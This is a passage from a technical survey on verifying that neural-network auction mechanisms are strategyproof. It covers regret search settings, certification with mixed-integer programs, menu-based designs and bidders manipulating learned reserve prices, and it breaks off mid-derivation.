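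*Games and Meta-Games* (2015), which designs payment rules for auctions of bundles, sets out four measures that differ in what the bidder knows.

| Measure | What the bidder knows when choosing a lie | How it combines sets of true values |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | Everyone's values | Takes the worst |
| Expected ex post regret, used for RegretNet | Everyone's values | Averages |
| Ex-interim gain | Her own values and how likely the rivals' values are | Averages |
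| Ex-ante gain | Only how likely all the values are, including her own | Averages |

The ex-interim measure best matches what most real bidders know, but it is hard to compute because each candidate false bid requires a separate average over the rivals' possible bids. Expected regret is easier to compute, and it is cautious because it assumes attackers know more than most real bidders do.

However, averaging over a bidder's own values can hide a serious flaw. An average regret of 0.001 could mean that everyone gains 0.001, or that one bidder in a thousand gains 1. In *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) therefore take the largest expected gain over all the true values a bidder might have, and average only over the rivals' values. They prove a bound on their estimate's error for hand-designed formats such as first-price auctions, but not for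 neural networks. They also point out that samples cannot measure worst-case regret, since the worst set of values may never appear in the sample.

### How much the settings change the answer

Researchers have never agreed on how many starts and steps a test needs. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) examined four trained auction networks, each with its own settings.

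RegretNet had by far the heaviest test, with 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game* (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020) introduced ALGnet, which replaces the search inside training with a second network that learns to predict the best lie. You et al. list its test settings as 300 starts and 300 steps at 0.001. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) introduced RegretFormer, which uses attention layers, as language models do, and has its designer set a limit on regret as a share of revenue. Its test used one start and 1,000 steps at 0.1. CITransNet, which also reads descriptions of the bidders and items, used 100 starts and 200 steps at 0.001.

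You et al. then swapped the settings among three of the networks. The auction had three bidders and ten items, with all values drawn uniformly from [0,1].

| Network | Regret with RegretNet's settings | Regret with ALGnet's settings | Regret with RegretFormer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

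ALGnet's regret looked about the same as RegretNet's when each network was tested with its own settings, but it was three times as high with RegretNet's settings. On RegretFormer, ALGnet's settings found 28 times as much regret as RegretFormer's own, and almost 14 times as much as RegretNet's, which used 22 times as many steps in total. This is probably because ALGnet's settings had a smaller learning rate, since a step of 0.1 can jump over a narrow peak, as in the one-item example. But the same small learning rate found only a quarter of RegretNet's regret, so no single setting was best for every network.

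When You and colleagues varied ALGnet's settings, adding steps to the search uncovered more regret than adding starts. A search with 300 starts and 1,000 steps found regret of 0.00463 in 6.3 hours, while one with 1,000 starts and 300 steps found 0.00259 in 6.7 hours. With 300 starts, the estimate rose from 0.00014 at 100 steps to 0.00156 at 300 and 0.00389 at 500, then levelled off at around 1,000 steps.

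That pattern makes sense if the search ended before the bids reached a peak. Adam, a common optimiser that RegretNet also uses, moves each number in a bid by roughly the learning rate at every step. At a learning rate of 0.001, each number can move about 0.3 in 300 steps and needs about 1,000 steps to cross the range from 0 to 1.

Short searches are still in use. In November 2026, Kong and colleagues reported three repeats of 20 starts, with 200 Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.001, which lets each bid move only about 0.2 from its starting point. They reuse the same starts to compare edited versions of one auction, so a shortfall common to all the versions matters less to them, though it would matter a great deal in a release test.

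### Checking one item at a time

You and colleagues also propose a quick way to catch a search that has failed. For each item, try 1,000 evenly spaced bids between 0 and 1 while the bidder's other bids stay truthful, and record the largest gain. Then take the largest of these gains across the items:

$$\mathrm{rgt}_i \;\ge\; \max_j \; \mathrm{rgt}_{i,j},$$

where $\mathrm{rgt}_{i,j}$ is the most that bidder $i$ can gain by lying about item $j$ alone. The inequality holds because a lie about one item is still a lie, so the best lie overall must gain at least as much. With ten items this takes 10,000 trials for each bidder and set of values. Trying every combination of the same bids would take $10^{30}$.

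For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the item-by-item limit was 0.00217 and took about five minutes to compute. The original search took two hours and gave a figure of 0.00156. True regret cannot be below the limit, so the original figure was too low, and showing this did not require a better search.

Passing this check is much weaker evidence than failing it. With five bidders and ten items, ALGnet's original figure (0.00248) nearly matched the item-by-item limit (0.00249), but a long search found 0.00524. The limit is weak when the best lie changes several bids together. In the ten-item version of the earlier example, where the flaw appears only if all ten bids are low, no lie about a single item would reveal it.

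You et al. also add up the single-item gains as a rough estimate of total regret. For ALGnet with three bidders, the sum was 0.00628, while the best lies their searches found gained less than 0.005. The sum can therefore be too high, and it can also be too low when lies about several items work only in combination. It is useful for spotting a problem, but it is not an upper or lower bound on regret.

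The spacing of the trial bids also matters, especially when a tiny change in a bid decides who wins. Balcan and colleagues give an example of a first-price auction in which a bidder values the item at 1 and her rival's four sampled bids are between 0.775 and 0.85. If the tester tries only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the first four always lose and the last wins but gains nothing. The tester therefore finds no profitable false bid, even though a bid just above 0.85 would gain almost 0.15 every time.

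Gradient search does badly on auctions like this because the slope on either side of a jump doesn't reveal the jump. JTransNet has these jumps because it allocates advertising slots without a lottery. If the 30 false bids its designers tried were evenly spaced, they were 5% of the true value apart, so a profitable bid could easily lie between two of them.

### Starting from good guesses

The single-item lies are also good places to start a gradient search. You and colleagues' guided search begins from:

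- the best single-item lies combined into one bid;
- each single-item lie on its own, with the other bids truthful;
- random variations on the combined bid;
- random variations on the truthful bid;
- a few completely random bids.

For RegretNet and ALGnet, the search needed only the combined bid and the single-item lies as starting points, which makes 11 starts in a ten-item auction. In ALGnet's auction with five bidders and ten items, this search took 1.19 hours and found regret of 0.00525. A search with 1,000 random starts and 2,000 steps took 216.9 hours and found regret of 0.00524.

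They could compare the guided search with an exhaustive one for smaller auctions. With five bidders and two items, the exhaustive search found regret of 0.00039 in 86 hours, and the guided search found 0.00038 in nine minutes. They compared the two only for ALGnet with two items, so the result is limited evidence that the guided search works as well for larger auctions or other networks. RegretFormer needed 80 starts of each random kind, or 251 in total with ten items. A tester who used the 11 starts that were enough for ALGnet could have missed much of RegretFormer's regret.

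The guided search gave these results when You and colleagues applied it to all four networks. The ratios come from their reported figures.

| Network | Bidders and items | Regret with original test | Regret with guided search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3 and 10 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 1.0 |
| RegretNet | 5 and 10 | 0.00472 | 0.00525 | 1.1 |
| ALGnet | 3 and 10 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 3.0 |
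| ALGnet | 5 and 10 | 0.00248 | 0.00519 | 2.1 |
| CITransNet | 2 and 5 | 0.00011 | 0.00069 | 6.3 |
| CITransNet | 3 and 10 | 0.00024 | 0.00482 | 20 |
| RegretFormer | 2 and 2 | 0.00059 | 0.02165 | 37 |
| RegretFormer | 2 and 5 | 0.00154 | 0.04255 | 28 |
| RegretFormer | 3 and 10 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 71 |

You et al. describe RegretFormer's increase in the last row as "over 40 times", but their figures give about 71. They trained RegretFormer for two bidders and two items under a limit ten times stricter. Its original test then reported a regret of only 0.00004, while the guided search found 0.018, more than 400 times as much. The stricter limit on estimated regret did little to reduce the regret that the original test missed.

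RegretFormer's revenue in the three-bidder auction was 6.18, compared with 5.54 for RegretNet. Bidders in RegretFormer's auction therefore paid about 2.06 each on average. If the regret figure is also an average per bidder, as in the original work on both networks, a bidder could gain about 18% of that payment by lying. The revenue figure assumes that everyone bids truthfully, so it is a poor guide to what the auction would earn from bidders who had found these lies.

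The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. Ivanov and colleagues reported regret of 0.00179 for RegretFormer in this setting, but You and colleagues got 0.00517 when they reran it with the original settings. For ALGnet, Rahme and colleagues reported 0.00193, and the rerun gave 0.00156. The networks in the rerun may therefore differ from the published ones, and You and colleagues do not report how much regret varies between training runs. The direction of the finding is much more certain, because each larger figure comes from specific false bids whose gains anyone with the network can check, and the true regret could be even higher.

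### Why an earlier check found nothing wrong

Ivanov and colleagues had worried about this problem themselves. RegretFormer earned more than its rivals at about the same estimated regret, and they wanted to know whether it was a better auction or whether profitable false bids against it were just harder to find. They devised a "cross-misreport" check, which takes the best false bids found against one network and tries them on another. If the search against RegretFormer was missing profitable false bids, those found against other networks might do better.

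Ivanov and colleagues compared RegretFormer with RegretNet and with EquivariantNet, a network that ignores the order of bidders and items. With three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer's own search found regret of 0.00222, while false bids taken from each of the other two networks gained 0.00178. In the smaller auctions, false bids from other networks sometimes gained slightly more, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. They concluded that they had no evidence that regret was underestimated.

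They also trained a RegretNet to imitate RegretFormer, searched the copy for profitable false bids, and tried those bids on RegretFormer. With three bidders and ten items, these bids gained 0.00258, compared with 0.00238 for bids found by searching RegretFormer directly. The small difference again seemed to suggest that the direct search had not missed much larger gains.

Both results are compatible with a large undetected regret. All the searches used 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, so if steps of that size skip the profitable bids, running three searches is no more likely to find them than running one. Lies also transfer poorly between networks. The lies found against RegretFormer gained only 0.00012 on RegretNet, while those found by RegretNet's own search gained 0.00198. If RegretFormer has a flaw that the other networks lack, searching those networks gives no reason to try the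 bids that exploit it.

The check can still catch some failures. Ivanov and colleagues also trained each network on a mixture of auctions with two or three bidders and three to seven items. In that setting, false bids found for RegretNet and RegretFormer gained more on EquivariantNet than the false bids found for EquivariantNet itself, which showed that the search on EquivariantNet was too weak. A failed cross-misreport check therefore proves that the search underestimated the gain from false bids, while a pass is weak evidence that the search is adequate.

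### A minimum protocol

You and colleagues' results suggest a reasonable minimum for a trained auction, though a tester with a valuable auction to protect should do more.

1. **Use fresh values.** Draw 10,000 sets of true values that played no part in training, as Dütting and colleagues did, and test every bidder. If the seller has records of real bids, run a second test with rivals' bids drawn from those, since real rivals may not be truthful.
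2. **Scan each item.** Try about 1,000 bids per item, with the other bids truthful, and record the largest gain as the minimum that any later search must reach.
3. **Mix the starting points.** Combine the guided starts with random ones, and add lies found against earlier versions of the auction.
4. **Vary the learning rate.** Try at least 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Allow enough steps for a bid to cross the whole range, and keep the best bid seen at any point on the way.
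5. **Increase the effort until the answer settles.** Double the steps, then the starts, until neither adds more than a few per cent. ALGnet's estimate rose by less than 1% between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, but had more than doubled between 300 and 500.
6. **Check the search on an easier problem.** Train a two-item version and compare the result with an exhaustive search. The tester can also plant a known flaw in a copy of the full auction and see whether the search finds it.
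7. **Report the details.** Give the average gain, the 99th percentile and the largest gain, along with the starts, steps, learning rates and computing time. Save the profitable bids and try them again after every retraining.

Increasing the search effort until the regret estimate settles takes the most computation, so it makes sense to do this on a few hundred sets of values and use the resulting settings for the full test. The tester should also save the sets of values with the highest regret and search those again with more starts, because the average regret can settle while the search is still missing the largest gains.

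### Signs of a weak search

An estimate of the gain from false bids is definitely too low if it is below the item-by-item limit or if another network's false bids gain more. The search has not finished if the estimate still rises when the tester adds steps or starts, or if it changes several-fold with the learning rate. Repeats that begin from different random bids should also agree closely. If only one start in a thousand leads to the best false bid found, the search may well have missed a better one.

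Unusually high revenue is another reason for suspicion. For auctions with one buyer, Rahme and colleagues prove a result they attribute to Noam Nisan: any auction with average revenue $P$ and average regret $R$ can be turned into a strategyproof one that earns at least $(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{R})^2$. A strategyproof auction cannot earn more than the optimum $P^*$, so when $P$ is above $P^*$,

$$R \;\ge\; \big(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{P^*}\big)^2.$$

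In Ivanov and colleagues' experiments with two items and one buyer, EquivariantNet earned 0.586, while the optimal revenue is 0.550. Sampling error aside, its regret must therefore have been at least 0.00057. The search estimated regret at 0.00065, which is consistent with that minimum, but an estimate of 0.0003 would have been too low.

Nobody has proved the same result for strategyproof auctions with several bidders, and the best possible revenue in those auctions is usually unknown anyway. A tester can still compare networks trained for the same auction. If one earns much more than the others at the same estimated regret, as RegretFormer did, she should search that network hardest for profitable false bids.

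## Proving a limit on what a false bid can gain

A search may find a profitable false bid, but it can't prove that no other false bid would gain more. For some trained auctions, a solver can find the false bid that provably gains the most for a given set of true values. That gain, called the certified regret, is the limit on what a false bid can gain with those values. Solvers can handle only certain kinds of network, so the designer has to choose a suitable one before training.

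### Turning a network into a mixed-integer program

Many neural networks are built from units that multiply their inputs by fixed weights, add up the results to get a number $\hat x$, and output $x = \max(0, \hat x)$. A unit is on when $\hat x$ is positive and off otherwise. If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to one linear formula and the best bid would be easy to find. But the pattern of on and off units changes from one range of bids to another, and 100 units have up to $2^{100}$ patterns.

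In the earlier one-item example, the bidder's utility was linear between the six bids in the table. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so her best bid must be one of those six. Comparing them proves that it is 0.1 and that her regret is exactly 0.20. Most gradient searches missed that bid. A real network has far too many corners to list, so the solver needs a way to skip most of them.

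A mixed-integer program does this. It is a linear program in which some variables can take only whole-number values. Here each unit gets a variable $\delta$, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose we know that $\hat x$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. These constraints then describe the unit exactly:

$$x \ge 0, \quad x \ge \hat x, \quad x \le u\,\delta, \quad x \le \hat x - l(1-\delta), \quad \delta \in \{0,1\}.$$

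If $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $x = \hat x$. If $\delta = 0$, the first and third force $x = 0$. For example, a unit might have $\hat x = 2b - 1$, where the bid $b$ is between 0 and 1, so $l = -1$ and $u = 1$. At a bid of 0.3, $\hat x$ is −0.4. Setting $\delta = 1$ would require $x$ to be at least 0 and at most −0.4, which is impossible, so the unit is off ($\delta = 0$) and outputs 0. At a bid of 0.8, $\hat x$ is 0.6, only $\delta = 1$ is possible, and the unit outputs 0.6.

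The full program has one such set of constraints for every unit. It holds the rivals' bids at their true values and chooses bidder $i$'s bid to maximise her utility,

$$\max_{b_i} \; \sum_j v_{ij} z_{ij} - p_i,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is her chance of getting item $j$ and $p_i$ is her payment. Subtracting her truthful utility gives her regret.

The solver first lets every $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem easy to solve but allows extra solutions, so the answer is an upper limit on what the bidder can get. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, one with a chosen $\delta$ fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1, and repeats the process on each. It discards any branch whose upper limit is below the utility from the best lie found so far. It finishes when the overall upper limit equals that utility. A tester who stops it early still has a valid limit,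 though a looser one.

Tight values of $l$ and $u$ save the solver a lot of time. In the example above, a fractional $\delta$ lets the unit output up to 0.3 at a bid of 0.3, when the true output is 0. If we knew only that $\hat x$ was between −10 and 10, the unit could output up to 4.8 at the same bid, and the solver would have to explore many more branches to rule that out.

### The first certified auctions

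In 2020 Michael Curry, Ping-Yeh Chiang and colleagues were the first to apply this method to learned auctions, in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*. They had to change RegretNet because it contains curves and products that a linear solver cannot represent.

RegretNet divides each item among the bidders with softmax, a function based on exponentials. The modified network instead uses sparsemax, which picks the valid set of shares closest to the network's raw scores and is made of straight pieces. For scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, softmax gives shares of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The modified network also replaces the smooth curve that sets each bidder's payment fraction with a similar one made of straight segments.

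Payments were harder to fix because RegretNet multiplies the payment fraction by the bids and the allocation, and a linear program cannot multiply variables together. One version of the network kept this formula and used a slower solver that can handle products. Another produced payments directly, with a training penalty for overcharging. This second version no longer guaranteed that truthful bidders never pay more than their items are worth. It overcharged them in about 5% of the sampled sets of values, though never by more than 0.0083.

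Training also rewarded units for staying always on or always off. Such a unit needs no $\delta$, so the programs were faster to solve.

The table compares the average regret that a gradient search found with the average certified regret. All bidders' values are uniform on [0,1], and the two-bidder rows show the first bidder's regret.

| Bidders and items | Payments | Steady units rewarded | Estimated regret | Certified regret | Estimated as share of certified | Average solve time |
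|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Product | No | 0.014 | 0.019 | 73% | 25.6 s |
| 1 and 2 | Product | Yes | 0.003 | 0.004 | 70% | 7.2 s |
| 1 and 2 | Direct | Yes | 0.009 | 0.011 | 84% | 0.03 s |
| 2 and 2 | Product | No | 0.009 | 0.014 | 64% | 13.9 s |
| 2 and 2 | Product | Yes | 0.008 | 0.013 | 63% | 5.8 s |
| 2 and 2 | Direct | Yes | 0.006 | 0.011 | 53% | 5.5 s |

The search therefore found between 53% and 84% of the actual regret. These percentages are rough, because the estimates come from 3,000 sets of values and the certificates from 1,000 different ones. The search also took only 1,000 steps from the truthful bid. The guided search of You and colleagues might have closed much of the gap, but measuring the gap required the solver.

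Each certificate covers a single set of true values. The average certified regret is taken over a sample of these sets, so it doesn't limit the regret at values outside the sample. This matters because regret varied widely between sets of values. With two bidders and two items, regret averaged between 0.01 and 0.02 but was near 0.1 at a few sets of values. Revenue was about 0.88, or 0.44 per bidder, so a bidder with those values could gain almost a quarter of the average payment by lying.

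Solve times grow quickly with the number of items. With three bidders and direct payments, a certificate took about 5 seconds for two items and 72 seconds for three. Adding bidders affects solve times less, because the rivals' bids are constants in the program. With three items, a certificate took longer for two bidders (161 seconds) than for three, which Curry, Chiang and colleagues could not fully explain. At 72 seconds per certificate, certifying all three bidders at 10,000 sets of values would take 25 days on the desktop computer they used, although a tester could split the work across many machines.

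A tester cannot use this method directly on a finished network that contains softmax. She could train a piecewise-linear copy and certify that, but the certificate would apply only to the copy.

### Checking every set of values at once

For a single item, a solver can do much better. Under Myerson's condition, the payments follow from who wins, so a tester only has to check that a winner keeps winning when she raises her bid. The solver can check this for all possible bids at once by treating everyone's bids as variables.

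In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) use this to design auctions for bidders whose values are correlated, such as two power companies whose bids may both depend on the price of gas. Myerson's optimal auction assumes independent values. The natural extension computes each bidder's virtual value given the others' bids, and sells to the bidder whose virtual value is highest. But when Ann raises her bid, Bob's virtual value may then rise by more than hers, and she can lose an item she was winning. For three or more bidders, even finding an approximately optimal auction without lotteries is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and computer scientists doubt that one exists.

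Guo and colleagues start from a variant of virtual value called marginal profit. If $F_i$ and $f_i$ describe bidder $i$'s value given the others' bids, it is

$$m_i(x) = -\frac{1}{f_i(x)} \, \frac{d}{dx} \Big[ \max_{x' \ge x} x'\big(1 - F_i(x')\big) \Big].$$

The bracketed term is the most the seller can earn from this bidder with a price of at least $x$. For a value uniform on [0,1], marginal profit is $2x - 1$ when $x$ is above 1/2 and zero when it is below, so it equals virtual value with negative values replaced by zero. A later step sets the reserve price.

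The "greedy" rule always sells to the bidder with the highest marginal profit. It usually isn't strategyproof, but its average revenue is an upper limit on what any strategyproof auction without lotteries can earn, so it is a useful benchmark. Guo and colleagues train a very small network, with two layers of 20 units, to imitate the greedy rule. The rule breaks Myerson's condition mostly in small patches of bids, which a network this small tends to smooth over.

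The solver then checks whether it did. For each bidder $i$ and each other outcome $j$ (a rival winning, or no sale), it looks for the largest rise in $i$'s bid that turns a win into a loss:

$$\max \; b_i' - b_i \quad \text{where } i \text{ wins at } (b_i, b_{-i}) \text{ and } j \text{ wins at } (b_i', b_{-i}).$$

With $n$ bidders this takes $n^2$ programs, so five bidders need 25. If none of them finds a rise above zero, the auction is strategyproof for every possible set of values. If one does, the solver's answer is a counterexample, and training continues with a penalty on it. If further training fails, a final step raises the winner's price until the condition holds.

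### One violation and its repair

Suppose Ann and Bob bid in whole dollars, and a trained network picks these winners.

| Bob's bid | Ann bids 1 | Ann bids 2 | Ann bids 3 | Ann bids 4 | Ann bids 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bob | Bob | Bob | Bob | Ann |
| 2 | Bob | Bob | Ann | Bob | Ann |
| 1 | Bob | Ann | Ann | Ann | Ann |

In every column, once Bob wins he keeps winning as he bids more, so his wins cause no problem. The problem is in the middle row, where Bob bids 2 and Ann wins with a bid of 3, loses with 4 and wins again with 5. If the item is worth 4 dollars to her, a truthful bid loses the item, but by bidding 3 she wins, pays 3 dollars and gains a dollar.

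Two bidders need four programs. The one that searches for a case where Ann loses the item to Bob by raising her bid finds the rise from 3 to 4, and the other three find nothing. Suppose the network gives Ann a 0.6 share of the item at a bid of 3 and 0.45 at a bid of 4. Guo and colleagues multiply the drop of 0.15 by 1,000, so training carries a penalty of 150 until the drop disappears. The network can remove the penalty by giving Ann the item when she bids 4 or giving Bob the item when she bids 3.

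If training doesn't remove the flaw, the solver corrects for it at auction time. After the bids are in, the solver finds the highest bid at which the network's chosen bidder would have lost, given the other bids. When Bob bids 2, Ann's highest losing bid is 4, so she must now bid 5 to win. If she bids 3, the network still picks her, but her bid is too low and the item stays unsold. If she bids 4, Bob wins as before. She can no longer gain by understating her value.

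After the repair, the seller loses a 3-dollar sale when Ann bids 3, but Ann pays 5 dollars instead of 3 when she bids 5. The overall effect on revenue therefore depends on how likely each bid is.

### Revenue and running time

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 65 distributions of values. They generated 40 at random for two to five bidders, built seven from magic squares and designed 12 to be difficult. Three were defined by smooth formulas, and three came from real bids on eBay, in an electricity market and in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions.

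The main comparison covers 17 two-bidder distributions. The verified small networks earned on average 0.26% less than the greedy upper limit. A RegretNet that Guo and colleagues adapted for verification by the same solver fell 2.7% short, and a second-price auction with the best reserve fell 4.2% short. With five bidders, the gaps were 0.87%, 2.8% and 2.4% respectively, so the verified RegretNet did slightly worse than the second-price auction.

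The comparison is somewhat unfair to RegretNet. The small networks learn from marginal profits, which can be computed only from the exact distribution of values, whereas RegretNet needs only samples. Guo and colleagues also trained both for the same number of steps, did little tuning of RegretNet, and say that it may need much more training. The small gap to the upper limit is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on how well RegretNet was trained. The real-data results, 2.0% against 22% for the second-price auction, are weaker evidence because the eBay distribution is based on only 13 auctions.

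Most networks needed neither counterexamples nor repair. With two bidders, the first training run passed the check on all but two distributions, which Guo and colleagues had designed with a solver to mislead the method. With more bidders, at least six in ten runs passed. Guo and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of the two hard distributions. The best networks that passed without counterexamples or repair earned 0.435 and 0.452, while the full method earned 0.444 and 0.463, or 2% to 3% more. On both distributions, the best auction used a network that never passed the check and had to be repaired.

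The checks are slow for all but tiny networks. The adapted RegretNet had two layers of 50 units, and verifying it for five bidders and one item took 21 to 100 minutes. A complete trial of the smaller network took from a few minutes to six hours, mostly for repairs at 10,000 sampled sets of bids. The method also works for several identical items if each bidder wants only one, but when the items differ, checking that winners keep winning is not enough.

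Guo and colleagues suggest that testers could audit other mechanisms by training a small network to imitate each one and verifying the imitation. Their own results are a reason for caution, because many of their imitations passed the check even though the greedy rule they imitated would have failed it.

### Auctions that are strategyproof by construction

A designer can avoid these checks by choosing a form of auction in which a buyer never gains by lying. With one buyer, the network can simply learn a menu of offers, each with a price, and the auction gives the buyer whichever offer is best according to her report. A false report can only get her another offer from the same menu, and a truthful report already gets her the best one. Adding "nothing, for free" to the menu makes the auction individually rational.

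RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RegretNet, works this way. So does the network that Shen, Tang and Zuo (2018) trained for the two-item, one-buyer problem in *Computer-aided mechanism design*. That network earned at least 99.9996% of the optimal revenue, so strategyproofness sacrificed almost no revenue. Even a menu with only two paid offers earned 0.546, compared with the optimum of 0.549, and a tester can check a menu that short by eye.

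Menus are harder to use with several bidders, because two of them may choose the same item. Each bidder's menu can depend on her rivals' bids, but not on her own. If the auction scaled back the winners' shares afterwards, Ann's outcome would depend on Bob's choice. His choice depends on his menu, which depends on her bid, so she could again gain by lying.

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) solves this in two stages. Training penalises menus that lead bidders to choose the same item. Mixed-integer programs then adjust the prices on a grid of possible bids until every bidder prefers an offer that is still available, by a safety margin, to any that is not. Because the network's outputs can change only by a limited amount between neighbouring grid points, the margin is meant to keep the choices compatible for bids between them.

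Without shortcuts, the price adjustment for two bidders and two items would have needed 10,000 programs of almost three hours each. Most menus needed little or no adjustment, which cut the work to 3,527 programs of about a second each. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. Wang and colleagues covered auctions with up to eight bidders and two items, and with two bidders and up to ten items. They handled only bidders who value a set of items at the sum of the items' values, or who want just one item. Kong and colleagues cite newer work that extends menus to large auctions of bundles.

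The table shows revenue in tests with two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1]. AMenuNet learns weights and bonuses for a standard form of strategyproof auction that is too narrow to include the best auctions.

| Auction | Strategyproof | Revenue, 2 items | Revenue, 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate second-price auctions, no reserve | Yes | 0.667 | 1.667 |
| Separate Myerson auctions | Yes | 0.833 | 2.083 |
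| AMenuNet | Yes | 0.863 | 2.277 |
| GemNet | Yes | 0.878 | 2.310 |
| Better of RegretNet and RegretFormer | No | 0.908 | 2.437 |

GemNet appears to give up 3% to 5% of revenue, but much of that revenue may not have been available to any strategyproof auction, meaning one where no bidder can gain by bidding falsely. In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) computed an upper limit on what such an auction can earn. They give a weight to each condition that prevents a bidder from gaining by a particular false bid, and choose the weights so that all the payments cancel when the weighted conditions are added together. The remaining terms give the limit. A neural network chooses the weights, and any weights that make the payments cancel give a valid limit, so poor training makes the limit looser but never wrong.

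For two bidders and two items, the ceiling is within 1.8% of GemNet's revenue. The 0.908 in the table is 3.4% above GemNet's revenue, so it is more than any strategyproof auction could earn. For three bidders and two items, the ceiling is within 3.7%. A tester can use revenue above such a ceiling to catch a weak search even with several bidders, as long as the auction is individually rational. So far, such ceilings exist only for small auctions.

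Building in strategyproofness can lose much more revenue if the form is too narrow. Guo and colleagues give an example with one item. Half the time Ann's value is 1 and Bob's is 0, and half the time Ann's is 0.5 and Bob's is a tiny positive amount. The seller should charge Ann 1 when Bob bids 0 and 0.5 when he bids the tiny amount, which earns 0.75 on average. MyersonNet, another network from Dütting and colleagues, scores each bidder on her own bid alone, so a higher bid from Bob can never lower Ann's price. It can therefore earn at most about 0.5, a third less. In tests with five correlated bidders, MyersonNet fell 19% short of the greedy limit, or 3.3% short when Guo and colleagues trained it with their own method. Their verified networks fell 0.87% short.

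For one buyer, a menu is the obvious choice. For one item with a few bidders, the verified small networks have the best evidence. GemNet is worth trying for a handful of items. For an auction with five bidders and ten items, the largest that Dütting and colleagues tried, none of these methods has been shown to work, so a tester has to rely on searching for false bids.

### What a proof leaves out

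All these proofs concern one bidder who misreports to a fixed auction. In the example of Ann and Bob, the auction that earns 0.75 is strategyproof. But when Ann's value is 1 and Bob's is 0, she could pay Bob a little to bid the tiny amount, and her price would fall from 1 to 0.5. If "Bob" were a second account of hers, she wouldn't have to pay him. The solver would not detect either scheme, because neither bidder can gain by lying alone.

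A proof also covers only the network that the solver examined, so the shopping site would need a new one after each Sunday's retraining. Even then, an advertiser could still bid low to influence the next week's prices.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that strategyproofness can be brittle when the distribution of values shifts. An auction proved strategyproof for every set of values remains strategyproof after such a shift, although it may earn less. But an average of certificates at sampled values only describes the distribution those values came from. If the rare values with regret near 0.1 became common, the average would rise even if the network stayed the same.

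Wang and colleagues' proof may contain a mistake. Its safety margin assumes that if the value of each item moves by up to half a grid step, the value of a bundle moves by no more than that. This is true for bidders who want only one item, but for bidders who want every item, the value of a three-item bundle can move by one and a half steps. With three or more items, the published margin therefore looks too small to rule out selling an item twice, though a wider margin would fix this.

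Finally, the software that runs the auction may not match the mathematics. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, the solver's version of the auction agreed with the real network to about one part in a million, which is close enough. But a live system also has to read bids, round prices and send bills, and a fault in any of these steps can create a profitable false bid that the network would not allow. The tester should submit the most profitable false bids the solver found to the live software and compare the gains with the solver's figures. She should also test tied bids. Guo and colleagues ignore ties because two bids that can take any value almost never match exactly. Real bids come in whole cents and often match, and software that mishandles a tie could sell the item twice.

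## Testing whether bidders can steer what the mechanism learns

An auction that is strategyproof today can still reward a false bid if the seller uses today's bids to set tomorrow's rule. Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, describe a seller who offers one item a day to whichever bidder arrives, at a price set before the bid. The price is 0.5 on the first day. On each later day, it is the single price that would have earned the most from all earlier bids. No bid can change the price it faces, so nobody gains that day by lying.

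Suppose Ann arrives on the first two days and values the item at 0.4 each time. The first day's price is too high for her whatever she bids, so she loses nothing by bidding low. If she bids 0.4 that day, the second day's price is 0.4 and she gains nothing, but if she bids 0.01, the second day's price is 0.01 and she gains 0.39. Huang and colleagues warn that the price may end up close to zero when bidders reason like this.

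Bidders often lose something by lying. Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, give the example of a bakery that buys milk every day. It underbids for several days and goes without milk, so the producer's algorithm lowers the price. Whether the bakery gains overall depends on how many days of cheap milk follow, which searches and proofs that cover a single auction cannot take into account.

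### Two bidders with uniform values

Suppose Ann and Bob draw a new value for each item, independently and uniformly from [0,1]. The seller doesn't know this, so she estimates each bidder's distribution from that bidder's past bids and runs Myerson's auction on the estimates.

If both bid truthfully, she ends up with a second-price auction and a reserve of 1/2. Ann can win only if her value $v$ is above 1/2. Half the time Bob's value $w$ is below 1/2, and she pays the reserve. Otherwise she wins if $w$ is below $v$, and pays $w$. Her average gain per auction is

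$$\int_{1/2}^{1}\Big[\tfrac12\big(v-\tfrac12\big)+\int_{1/2}^{v}(v-w)\,dw\Big]dv=\int_{1/2}^{1}\tfrac12\big(v^2-\tfrac14\big)\,dv=\frac1{12}.$$

Now let Ann multiply every value by a number $\alpha$ below 1 and bid the result. The seller sees bids spread uniformly between 0 and $\alpha$, so she computes Ann's virtual value as

$$b-(\alpha-b)=2b-\alpha=\alpha(2v-1).$$

Ann's reserve falls to $\alpha/2$, and she still meets it exactly when $v$ is at least 1/2. Bob's virtual value is $2w-1$, as before. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, Ann's virtual value is too, so she loses to Bob almost every time his value is above 1/2. She wins when her value is above 1/2 and his is below, which happens a quarter of the time, and she pays only $\alpha/2$. Her average gain approaches

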